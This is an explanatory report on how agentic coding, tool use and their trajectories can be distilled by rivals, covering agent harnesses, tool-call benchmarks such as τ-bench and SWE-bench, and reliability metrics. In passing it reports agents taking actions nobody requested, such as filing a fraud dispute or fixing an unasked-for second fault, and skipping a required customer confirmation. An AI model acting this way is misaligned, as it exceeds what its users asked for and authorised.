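# Agentic coding, computer use and tool orchestration as targets of capability extraction

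## Agents, their records and what it means to extract a capability

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using Claude's outputs without permission to improve their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), each campaign targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, the abilities that most set Claude apart.

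A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it stops. The actions may be computer commands, edits to a program, searches or clicks on a screen. Coding agents are the best-known kind. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, date the first of them to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. Whether a rival can copy what an agent does depends a good deal on the records the agent leaves as it works.

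### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working directory, and the user's request. The model reads the context and emits either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In one example, the function is a shell, which runs commands on the user's machine, and the argument is a command that prints a README file. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the context, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call.

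An agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a code repository, a desktop or a company's database. The loop hardly changes from one environment to the next. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same loop and stopping rule to agents that move about and handle physical objects, but limits the model to one tool call at a time because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. Coding harnesses often let a model request several file reads at once.

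According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may use, where the system stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. Harnesses differ considerably. *SkVM* (2026), which names Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw as widely used ones, notes that some harnesses can start subordinate agents that work in parallel, while others only run steps in sequence.

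An agent's skill can sit in the model's parameters or in the harness, the software around the model. In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of building agents. In the older one, hand-written logic outside the model determines when to plan, when to call a tool and what to remember. In the newer one, training has put much of that into the model's parameters. A developer who trains on another model's outputs can hope to acquire what lies in the parameters. Logic in the harness is a separate matter, and sometimes there is no need to extract it because the harness is already public. OpenAI, for example, publishes the source code of the Codex command-line tool.

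### The record of a run

The ordered record of one attempt at a task is a trajectory. With o for an observation (what the model gets to see) and a for an action, it has the form

o1, a1, o2, a2, o3, a3, ...

The model chooses each action based on all the observations and actions before it. It samples action a_t from its policy, π(a | o1, a1, ..., o_t), which gives the probability of each possible action given that history.

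Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit built on the same loop as Claude Code, describes a short run in which an agent repairs a program that fails its tests. With one action to a line, the trajectory is:

1. o1: a request to fix the failing tests in an authentication module. a1: run the tests.
2. o2: three tests fail. a2: read the module and its test file.
3. o3: the text of both files. a3: edit the module.
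4. o4: confirmation of the edit. a4: run the tests again.
5. o5: all three tests pass. a5: report the fix, with no tool call, which ends the loop.

Providers count use in exchanges, each made up of a request to the model and its response. This small repair takes five exchanges at one action per request, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. The number of exchanges in agentic work can therefore be far larger than the number of tasks.

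In a trajectory, the model produces the actions on the provider's servers, and the environment produces the observations. For a local coding agent, that environment is the customer's own machine. The customer's harness has to handle both actions and observations. In Codex, for example, every new request begins with an exact copy of the previous prompt and adds the latest results at the end. A customer can therefore keep a fairly complete record of an agent's work without breaking into anything.

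The record still has gaps. Many models write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while thinking, before they act. *ReAct* (2022), an early statement of this pattern, treats a thought as a kind of action that, unlike a tool call, changes the context without affecting the environment. Researchers who train on trajectories usually want the thoughts too, and write each step as a triple of thought, action and observation, but commercial providers often withhold the thoughts. In Bolin's example, the customer receives a brief summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that the customer cannot read. Long runs can create a second gap. The context has a maximum size, and when a run approaches it, the harness replaces older material with a summary. The last request may therefore no longer contain the start of the job, though a log that the harness kept during the run still can.

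### Teachers and students

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The method is standard, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions.

Two forms of training come up throughout this subject. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example outputs, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score comes from a verifier, which is a test, a program or another model that judges whether an attempt succeeded. Sang and colleagues contrast the two methods as imitating a fixed set of trajectories and exploring to find out which actions lead to success.

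*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) shows the ordinary, uncontroversial use of agent records. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and the students were four smaller models from the same family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training set held 1,000 factual questions that each required two look-ups and 2,000 mathematics problems. The teacher worked through each question once as an agent, with a search tool or a Python interpreter. The researchers discarded the trajectories that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned the students on the rest.

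A teacher's outputs can also be used in reinforcement learning, where they need not be demonstrations. Anthropic's February account distinguishes campaigns that collect good responses for direct training from campaigns that generate large numbers of tasks for a student to practise on. It also describes prompts that had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Training on these grades is distillation as defined above, because they are outputs of the teacher, but it passes on the teacher's judgement of work, which is quite different from its ability to do the work. "Distillation" in these accusations therefore covers more than imitation.

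### What counts as capability extraction

In this report, capability extraction means distilling another developer's model without permission in order to reproduce its abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines illicit distillation more narrowly, requiring that the campaign also be covert and industrial in scale. Those two features are useful as evidence of intent, and they describe the cases Anthropic chose to publish. They seem less useful as part of the definition, because a student model can still learn from ten thousand trajectories gathered openly against the provider's terms.

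Extraction differs from ordinary distillation in that it is done without permission, which is a matter of contract. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), likewise calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique and objects, among other things, to the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Nobody can therefore recognise capability extraction from the mathematics of a training run, because the same code and the same kind of data may be part of a laboratory's routine work on its own models or a violation of somebody else's terms.

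Capability extraction is easy to confuse with several related activities. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up its parameters, has the model itself and can use it without any training. A developer who extracts a capability has only the model's outputs, and uses them to train a different model that behaves like the first to some degree in the situations those outputs covered. An attacker who recovers training data wants text that the model memorised, such as private records or copyrighted books, and prompts the model to reproduce it without training a second model. Distilling an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, is not extraction if the licence allows it. It may be extraction if the licence forbids it, because publishing a model's parameters does not by itself permit every use.

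A company that pays for a coding agent and simply uses it to produce software receives outputs without training a model on them, even if the company is a competitor. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development, alongside the charge that it distilled Claude's abilities. Anthropic's September account similarly describes Alibaba's use of Claude for research engineering as "beyond distillation". Such use may break other rules and may help a rival a great deal, but the help comes as finished work.

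The line between research engineering and distillation is sometimes unclear. Anthropic counts help with reinforcement-learning environments as research engineering, but in February it had counted the mass production of reinforcement-learning tasks as a goal of distillation. Environments and tasks are closely related, and both shape what a student model learns. One can defend the distinction on the grounds that tasks are training data and an environment is infrastructure, but it would be hard to apply to a single script that contains both.

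It is harder to say whether a firm has extracted a capability when it trains on code that a rival's model wrote during ordinary work. Suppose a firm sells accounting software and also trains language models. For a year, its programmers build the software with a rival's coding agent. The firm then trains its own model on the repository so that the model will learn the code. The rival's model wrote much of that code, so in the literal sense a student is learning from a teacher's outputs.

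Training on the repository probably does not extract the rival agent's capability. The firm wants a model that knows its product, and the repository stores only finished files and a history of saved versions. It leaves out the test runs, the files that the agent opened and found irrelevant, and the edits that it abandoned within the hour. Of the five-line repair above, it would keep the outcome of a3 and little else. A student trained on this material might pick up some of the rival's coding habits, but it would learn little about how the rival's agent finds a fault.

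The answer changes if the firm trains on its session logs. It may already have these, since the software behind Anthropic's Agent SDK writes session transcripts to the local disk. The logs hold whole trajectories, and a competitor that trains a general coding agent on them is trying to copy how the rival agent works, which is the capability. Whether the firm has permission is a separate question. A contract could forbid training on any output, including the repository, and a firm that trained only on the repository would then be in breach despite having extracted very little.

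The provider cannot tell the two versions of the case apart, because it sees the coding sessions but not what the firm later trains on. Anthropic describes inferring purpose from huge volumes of near-identical prompts concentrated on a few abilities. A year of genuine programming would not produce such traffic, whichever folder the firm later trained on.

### Answers and trajectories as things to copy

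A chatbot's answer is a single response to a single question, and a student trained on many such pairs learns to give similar answers to similar questions. An agent's trajectory, by contrast, contains decisions that the teacher made in response to results. In the repository repair, the agent opened two files because three tests had failed, and edited one of them because of what it had read.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the gap with a question about what $100 of Apple stock bought in 2010 would be worth in 2020. A large model can answer by recalling the prices and doing the arithmetic in prose. A small student trained on that answer learns from an example that depends on facts it lacks and arithmetic it may get wrong, and those facts won't help with a question about another company. If the teacher instead works as an agent, the student sees it search for the price and use a program for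 the calculation, a procedure that also works for other companies. Trajectories can also show the agent revising its code when the interpreter returns an error, or rephrasing a query when a search returns too little. *AgentDistill* (2025) makes the related point that training on whole trajectories preserves the teacher's reasoning, its use of tools and the way it breaks a task into parts.

Such material is scarce elsewhere. Sang and colleagues argue that the natural text used for pretraining contains many questions and answers but rarely the full sequence of steps between them, and that paying people to write out complete trajectories for long tasks is prohibitively expensive and often infeasible. They add that a model can learn from a log of human clicks what people tend to do when a given screen appears, but it can also learn what each click caused if the log includes the state of the screen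 afterward. Their argument concerns agents that gather this experience by acting for themselves. It applies with less force to a student model that only reads a teacher's records, because those records show only the results of the actions the teacher chose.

Trajectories are also practical to copy because many of them end in a result that a program can check. Kang and colleagues kept only the runs that reached the right answer, and *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) applies the same filter. In the repair example, the record includes the test result, in o5. By contrast, somebody has to read a chatbot's advice on how to word a difficult letter to judge whether it is good. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a repair is correct, but the tests let a copier discard many failed attempts without looking at them.

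## Tool use and how it is tested

An agent acts on its environment through tool calls, so a student model that copies an agent has to learn to make them. A call consists of a function name and a few arguments, and making one requires several decisions. An agent can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

### The parts of a tool call

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes the full definition of `exchange_delivered_order_items`, a tool from a simulated online shop. According to its plain-English description, the tool swaps items in a delivered order for others of the same product type. The agent can do this only once per order, and the customer must agree first. The argument schema lists what a call must contain: an order number, the items to give back, the new items in the same sequence, and a payment method for any difference in price. Each argument has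 a type, such as text or a list, and a hint, such as that order numbers begin with a hash sign.

When the model calls the tool, the function first checks the values. If the order has not been delivered, the function returns an error message and changes nothing. If the checks pass, it updates the order and returns the new record.

The agent first has to decide whether to call a tool at all. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reviewed thousands of agent runs in a simulated bank and reported in *τ-knowledge* (2026) that many models performed the right actions but then added others that nobody had requested, such as a fraud dispute on top of a replacement card. The agent also has to pick the right tool. The online shop has one tool for modifying the items in a pending order and another for exchanging items in a delivered one, so the agent must look up the order's status before choosing.

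Wrong arguments in tool calls caused many agent failures in 2024. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and attributed 55% of the failures to wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer. The agent usually chose a suitable tool but filled in a wrong value. In one run, the customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a dimmer one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to find the only lamp in stock that matched the request. Weaker models made cruder mistakes, such as using identifiers that did not exist. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this about twice per task, compared with about once every two tasks for GPT-4o.

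Agents also misread results and respond badly to errors. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, describe coding agents that overlook diagnostic information, repeat a failed call without addressing the reported cause, or persist with a strategy that has stopped working. They built software that detects these patterns and adds a reminder to the agent's context. In one run, an agent that had issued the same search three times in a row switched to running the tests after the reminder. They tested four forms of assistance with three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks. Agents stuck in longer unproductive sequences made a substantive change after 62% to 91% of justified interventions, depending on the setting, but they fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. Agents may often repeat calls because they don't understand the bug, which stopping the repetition would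 not fix.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each combination of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, gives them a common format. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of related tools, such as those of a calendar or payments service. When a harness connects to it, the server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and an argument schema. The harness copies the list into the model's context, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results. The model still has to make every decision described above.

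MCP therefore makes it more valuable for a model to be able to use tools it has never seen. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Quantity* that many coding models do well with familiar interfaces because they recall those interfaces from training, and do worse when they must work from a new specification. To address this, they trained on varied tools, selecting a diverse subset from 30,000 real MCP tool definitions and using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the teacher to produce practice trajectories.

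One model instance played the customer, another played the agent, and a third invented the outputs of these tools, which had no real service behind them. The third instance tended to change the structure of a tool's output between calls, so the researchers fixed the structure after the first call. A developer who wants records of an agent's tool use therefore needs tool definitions and access to a teacher model, but not a real bank or airline. However, a student model trained this way learns from invented results, which may be tidier than those of a real service.

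### Cancelling a flight

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel an economy trip because she has fallen ill. She booked it three days ago and bought travel insurance with it. Under τ-bench's airline policy, any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or later if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may still cancel, but economy passengers need insurance and a covered reason, which means health or weather. Once a passenger has flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human.

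| Step | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Asks for the user ID, the reservation number and the reason | The policy requires it |
| Identity check | Calls `get_user_details` to open the customer's profile | Habit: the reservation already contains the user ID |
| Lookup | Calls `get_reservation_details` | The policy check needs the cabin, booking time and insurance |
| Policy check | Compares the reservation with the rules, without a tool call | The policy requires it |
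| Confirmation | Lists the details and waits for a "yes" | The policy requires it |
| Cancellation | Calls `cancel_reservation` | The task forces it |
| Afterwards | Calls `get_reservation_details` again to see that the cancellation worked | Habit |

The policy check is the critical step because, as the agent's policy states, the cancellation tool doesn't enforce the rules. If our customer had no insurance, `cancel_reservation` would still go through, and the agent would have issued a refund the airline did not owe.

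The `get_reservation_details` call in the table is hard to classify. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a tool mandatory for a task if every model that succeeds at the task uses it, and optional if only some of them do. In their example of a flight cancellation, `cancel_reservation` is mandatory and `get_reservation_details` is an optional double-check. Under the airline's policy, though, the agent can hardly skip that lookup, because it would then have to take the customer's word for the cabin and the insurance.

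The two classifications differ because success in τ-bench depends on the final state of the database, which a lookup doesn't change. An agent that cancels without doing the lookup will still succeed if the customer is entitled to a refund, and one such run is enough to classify the lookup as optional for every agent. The definition can also wrongly classify an unnecessary step as mandatory if all the successful models take it.

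The distinction between mandatory and unneeded tool calls is still useful for studying copying. Any competent agent will call `cancel_reservation` when the task requires it, so that call is almost no evidence of where the agent learned to use tools. An unneeded look at the customer's profile is stronger evidence, so researchers who compare models' tool habits set the mandatory calls aside. A teacher's trajectories don't label which calls were mandatory, so a student trained on them may also learn the unneeded ones.

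### From prompting to training

In early function calling, as Sang and colleagues describe it, the model only turned a direct request into one structured call, and the surrounding software did the rest. Prompting then extended the method to longer tasks. In 2022, ReAct used worked examples in the prompt to get a model to alternate between thoughts and actions. Another approach had the model write the whole plan first and then execute it, which is easy to follow but works poorly when a result differs from what the plan assumed.

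Toolformer, which Meta researchers published in 2023, was an early attempt to train a model to use tools. The model inserted possible calls to tools such as a calculator or a search engine into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls included. The model learned when a tool would help without people labelling each use, but it did not learn to carry out a long task while talking with a customer.

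By 2024, commercial models were trained for function calling, and Yao and colleagues found that it consistently outperformed ReAct-style prompting with the leading models. They also gave the function-calling agents an extra tool for writing down thoughts, but it did not help. They suggest this may be because most of the models had not been trained to reason that way. Developers have since trained models in reasoning and tool use together. Sang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which learned when and how to use tools as part of its reasoning, and Moonshot's K2, whose developers combined large numbers of synthetic tool-use trajectories with reinforcement learning. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to tool use in conversations with a user.

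Credit assignment, or working out which steps caused the outcome, is difficult in reinforcement learning for tool use. If an agent makes twelve calls and books the wrong flight, the simplest method gives all twelve the same bad score, even though eleven may have been sensible. Other methods estimate how much each step contributed, which gives a better signal but requires a way to judge intermediate steps. The tools' outputs also add noise, because they enter the context although the model did not write them. Some researchers therefore exclude retrieved text from the training signal, and others train only the part of the system that plans the calls and leave a fixed model to write them out. A developer who has a teacher's successful trajectories can avoid some of this difficulty, at least at the start, because the trajectories show what to do at each step.

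### Checking single calls

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began with tests of single calls. Each item gives a model a request and one or more function definitions. A program parses the model's output and compares it with a stored answer. The function name must match, the required arguments must be present, and each value must have the right type and be among the accepted ones. In some items, none of the functions suits the request, and the correct response is to make no call. This check is precise, takes little compute, and doesn't require running the function.

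It also leaves out most of what made the flight example difficult. A model asked to cancel a particular reservation and given a definition of `cancel_reservation` could pass with a single well-formed call, even though a real airline would first check the insurance. Yao and colleagues objected in 2024 that such benchmarks supplied all the necessary information in the opening instruction.

BFCL has since added multi-turn conversations. Chen and colleagues used a harder set of these, in which a parameter or function may be missing, or the relevant detail may be far back in a long context. They report that Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight coding model, scored 35.9%. A 30-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 36.7% after fine-tuning on 500 of their synthetic trajectories, and 40.4% after 5,000. These scores, from early 2026 or before, show that a model can write valid calls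 and still struggle to decide what to do when something is missing.

### Simulated customers

τ-bench tests the whole conversation. It gives the agent a set of tools and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. The customer model has an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one retail task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she will take whichever saves the most money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

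The customer can phrase all this in many ways, and the agent may look up whatever it likes, but only one final database is correct. When the conversation ends, the benchmark computes

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the database matches the correct one exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. For Mei Davis, the database must show the return of the water bottle and no other change, and the messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. To make sure that each retail task had a single correct outcome, the researchers ran it more than 40 times and inspected the ones that the agent rarely or never solved.

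This grading is fast and needs no human judge, but a correct final state does not prove that the agent followed the policy. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could issue the return without asking for the confirmation the policy requires and still score 1. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct database may be the unchanged one, which an agent can also produce by doing nothing. Anyone who selects a teacher's trajectories for training by this score will keep some of these runs, and the student may learn to skip the confirmation too.

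The benchmark also tests use of the policy more in its airline tasks than in its retail tasks. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 33.2% to 10.8% in airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail, where the model could evidently rely mostly on common sense about shops.

In the original benchmark the customer could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support, where the customer also has tools. For example, the agent can switch on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. The researchers generated 2,285 tasks by combining small faults, each with a function that causes it, a function that repairs it, and a check that the repair worked. They selected 114 of these tasks for the benchmark. The agents they tested did about 20 percentage points worse when they had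 to guide a customer than when they controlled all the tools themselves, so a good part of the difficulty came from communication.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that it made errors in 40% of the retail conversations and critical errors in 12%. In the telephone tasks, where the phone's state limits what the customer can report, the figures were 16% and 6%.

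### Scores in 2026

The older tasks have become fairly easy for leading models. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of them after outside audits and reports a score of about 85% for text agents that reason before acting. It also added spoken conversations with accents, background noise and interruptions. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the top score for voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

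Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark. While translating it into Japanese for *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instruction did not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could match the expected database only by luck. They also found a flaw in the scoring. When a model returned an empty response or a malformed call, the benchmark treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and dropped the attempt if the fault persisted. Small models produce many such responses, so the benchmark dropped many of their failures.

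The table gives their results for the English version, in percent. Empty and malformed responses count as failures in all figures except the first column of scores.

| Model | Airline, original scoring | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
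| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

Under the original scoring, a model with 4 billion parameters had the best airline result in the table. The airline scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B differ by at most two points between the two methods. That is enough to bring GPT-5.6 Sol level with GLM-5.2, but with only 50 airline tasks and three attempts at each, a gap of two or three points means little.

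On the Japanese version, which repaired the invalid tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the proprietary models, with 90.7% in airline, 84.5% in retail and 99.4% in telecom. The simulated customer remained a problem despite the repairs. A language model that classified GLM-5.2's retail failures attributed 36 to the customer and 23 to the agent.

Banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated bank with 698 internal documents and 97 tasks. Agents start with 14 tools and have to discover 51 others that are mentioned only in the documents. The average task takes 9.5 tool calls and draws on nearly 19 documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a program can grade all but one of the tasks without a model as judge. The best agent at the time, which used GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Giving agents exactly the documents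 they needed raised the best result only to 39.7%, so search was not the main obstacle. Agents also had to work out how the bank's rules interacted and in which order to apply them.

Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% with fewer than half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2. It searched again when something new came up in the conversation, while weaker agents tended to search once at the start and rely on what they found.

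All these tests cover a few invented businesses, each with its own small set of tools. Benchmarks that connect an agent to many tool servers at once test orchestration more heavily.

### One success or eight in a row

An average score does not tell a company how often an agent will fail the same kind of customer. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

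pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.8, it succeeds twice in a row with probability 0.64, four times with probability 0.41, and eight times with probability 0.17. Its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 0.999997. The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or quite unreliable, depending on whether a test requires one success in eight attempts or eight in a row.

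In practice nobody knows p. Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62. The estimate for pass@k is 1 minus the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures, so for pass@2 it is 1 − 1/45, or 0.98. The benchmark then averages these estimates over all tasks.

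The averaging is one reason the simple formula fails for a whole benchmark. GPT-5.5's 37.4% in banking would imply a pass^4 of 0.374^4, or about 2%, but Sierra measured 20.6%. Tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent that solves an easy task once will probably solve it again. If an agent always solved 80% of the tasks and never solved the others, its average, pass^8 and pass@8 would all be 0.8. Independence is more plausible for repeated attempts at a single task, since in τ-bench these differ only through the random choices of the two language models. In a real company, failures will often occur together because they share a cause, such as an ambiguous rule or a faulty tool.

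An airline that uses an agent to serve customers cares about pass^k because each customer gets one attempt, but a developer collecting trajectories to train a student needs only pass@k. If the teacher cancels a flight correctly once in eight attempts and a program can recognise that attempt, the developer keeps it and discards the other seven. An unreliable teacher can therefore still supply a clean set of examples, though this takes more exchanges.

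## Agentic coding and how it is tested

Public code repositories hold years of real bugs, along with the fixes and tests that programmers wrote for them, so coding tests don't need the invented company and simulated customer that the customer-service tests do. These ready-made tests probably make coding trajectories the easiest kind for a copier to sort into successes and failures.

### Completing code and carrying out a task

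The first widely used coding models completed code as a programmer typed. GitHub's Copilot did this from 2021 with an OpenAI model called Codex, a name OpenAI has since reused for its agent. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) distinguish such assistants from coding agents mainly by how much they do alone. An assistant suggests a line or a block, using context the editor has selected, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. An agent takes on a whole task, and the programmer reviews the finished change. The agent has to search the repository for the relevant code, and it can compile the program, run the tests and use the error messages to improve its work. In 2025, between 15% and 20% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents to some extent.

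Someone copying a completion model gets short pieces of code and the surrounding text. These don't show how anyone decided which file to open or what was wrong with it, because the programmer had already made those decisions. An agent makes them itself, so they are part of its trajectory.

### One fault, from report to repair

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software repairs. One of its tasks is to fix a fault in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The library's `separability_matrix` function, which determines which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs, gave wrong answers for some models built from other models. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) traces how several agents dealt with this task.

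To combine two models, the function places their matrices inside a larger one. For the right-hand model, a faulty line wrote 1 into every cell instead of copying the matrix. Suppose that model has two inputs and two outputs, and each output depends only on its own input. The correct block is

1 0
0 1

but the function produced

1 1
1 1

which means that both outputs depend on both inputs.

An agent running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took roughly these steps:

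1. It wrote a short script to reproduce the fault.
2. It traced the fault to the line that writes the 1s.
3. It changed the line to copy the matrix and ran the script again, which now passed.
4. It tried a more demanding combination of models, and the answer still looked wrong.
5. It undid its own repair to see how the original code handled this case.
6. It ran a four-line probe on another function in the same file and found that a call meant to shift the rows of a matrix first flattened the matrix into a single line of numbers.
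7. It corrected that call, restored the first repair and finished.

The agent made its first repair 13% of the way through the run, and the repository would have passed the benchmark's tests at that point. The agent spent most of the remaining time on a second fault that nobody had asked about. GPT-5.4 solved the same task with a single edit about halfway through its run. The benchmark counts both runs equally as successes. Many users would be glad of the second repair, though some maintainers would prefer it as a separate change.

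An agent can also ruin a run by continuing after it has found a correct solution. In a task from Django, a web framework, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct repair 15% of the way through the run. It later replaced the repair with a more complicated condition, revised that condition three times, and ended with code that failed the tests. A copier who keeps only successful runs would discard this one, even though it contains a correct repair.

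Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon's cloud division AWS, followed such changes across about 154,000 trajectories. For the two SWE-bench sets in their study, they measured how much of a known correct repair was present after each edit. If d(t) is the set of lines the agent has changed by time t, and P is the set of changed lines in one correct repair, the distance to a solution is

D(t) = 1 − max over P of |d(t) ∩ P| / |P|

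The correct repairs came mostly from the successful runs among 105 attempts at each task. D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced every line of some correct repair. A rise means the agent has undone useful work. In the Astropy run, D went from 1 to 0, back to 1, then to 0.5 and finally to 0.

Two models with the same score can work quite differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked at more than three times the level of Opus. Opus also increasingly ran the project's own tests in the second half of its runs, while Gemini relied on its own small scripts until near the end. The distance measure compares text, so a correct repair in unfamiliar wording can look far from a solution. Even so, students trained on these two teachers would see different ways of working.

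Some repository tasks have no test that shows when the agent has finished. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, recorded 408 runs in which an agent could only read code and had to explain how a repository worked. The agent ended each run by calling a special tool when it judged that it understood enough, unless it reached the turn limit first. Programmers must make the same judgement before editing code. A copier can see from the trajectory when the agent stopped reading, but has no test to check whether it stopped at a good time.

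### What the model contributes and what the harness does

In the Astropy run, the model decided to write a script, to doubt its first repair and to undo it. The harness ran the script, applied the edits and returned the results. A harness can offer the same powers in different forms, however, and Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested how much the form matters. They compared six interfaces:

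| Interface | What the agent can use |
|---|---|
| Shell only | Any shell command |
| Simple tools | The shell, plus separate tools to search, view, replace text and create files |
| Plain-language search | The shell, plus a second agent that searches the code on request |
| Python only | Blocks of Python code that the agent writes and runs |
| Hypothesis log | The shell, plus a tool for recording hypotheses and how likely they are |
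| Scratchpad | The shell, plus a tool for writing down thoughts |

None of these lets the agent do much that it couldn't already do in the shell. The search agent, for example, runs on the same model and uses ordinary shell commands. Xu and colleagues tested all six interfaces with three models, and each combination attempted 65 real issues ten times, for a total of 11,700 trajectories.

A model solved about the same share of issues whichever interface it used, but the interface changed how reliably it solved them and how many steps it took. In the table, pass^9 is the chance that nine attempts at the same issue all succeed.

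| Model | pass^9, shell only | pass^9, simple tools | Steps, shell only | Steps, Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 77 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 65 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 80 | 55 |

Simple tools helped the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, most. With only a shell, it made about three errors per run when interacting with the environment, while the other two models each made roughly half an error or less. Many of Qwen's errors were edits that left the program broken. With the simple tools, these fell from 1.64 per run to 0.19, and malformed commands almost disappeared. The study's headline result, a 4.7-fold gain in consistency, is Qwen's rise from 0.020 to 0.094. When Xu and colleagues repeated that comparison with 30 attempts per issue, consistency rose from 0.027 to 0.087, a gain of about 3.2 times. The improvement seems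 real, but the exact ratio depends heavily on a very small starting number.

The Python interface saved steps because an agent could search, edit and test in one block of code. The averages in the table fall by 28% to 40%, less than the 41.6% in the paper's abstract. Runs with fewer steps also cost less, since each new request includes the whole history of the run so far. Simple tools increased the number of steps for the two stronger models, which had already been combining several operations in one shell command and now had to split them up.

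Plain-language search led agents to more of the relevant files but also to more irrelevant ones. The final repairs were hardly more varied. The hypothesis log and the scratchpad had little effect, apparently because the models wrote in them what they would have written anyway. In most runs the agents recorded one hypothesis or none, so having a place to compare explanations didn't lead them to consider more.

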